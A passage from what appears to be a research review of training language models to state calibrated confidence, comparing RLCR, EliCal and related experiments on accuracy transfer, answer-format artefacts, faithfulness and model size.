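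Accuracy can change on new tasks too, sometimes for trivial reasons. In one version of RLCR, the model first imitated 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis and then trained on mathematics. Its accuracy on other subjects was 44%, compared with 51% for the version without the examples. Damani and colleagues found that this model often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the space for the answer. Accuracy rose to 50% when the prompt included a line warning against this.

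Something similar may explain why the accuracy of Cacioli's model on MMLU rose from 54% to 77% after training on trivia. The training changed the format of the model's answers, so Cacioli used a different parser for them. Two thousand trivia questions are unlikely to have taught the model that much about law or physics. The control model's results can't confirm this explanation or rule it out, because only 66 of its 498 answers were readable.

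EliCal predicted accuracy better on MMLU than an add-on trained only on graded answers. This fits the idea that agreement between answers means much the same thing in every subject, while the link between a question's features and the right answer varies by subject. Faithfulness might transfer more easily for that reason. Liu and colleagues trained on a single dataset and report better faithfulness across ten tasks, but if a faithful model's intrinsic confidence is too high on a new task, its stated confidence will be too.

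The models in the RLCR, EliCal and Gemma experiments and in the work by Wu and colleagues had 4 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models answer more of these questions correctly, so they have less overconfidence for a reward that lowers confidence to remove, and their remaining errors may be harder to recognise.
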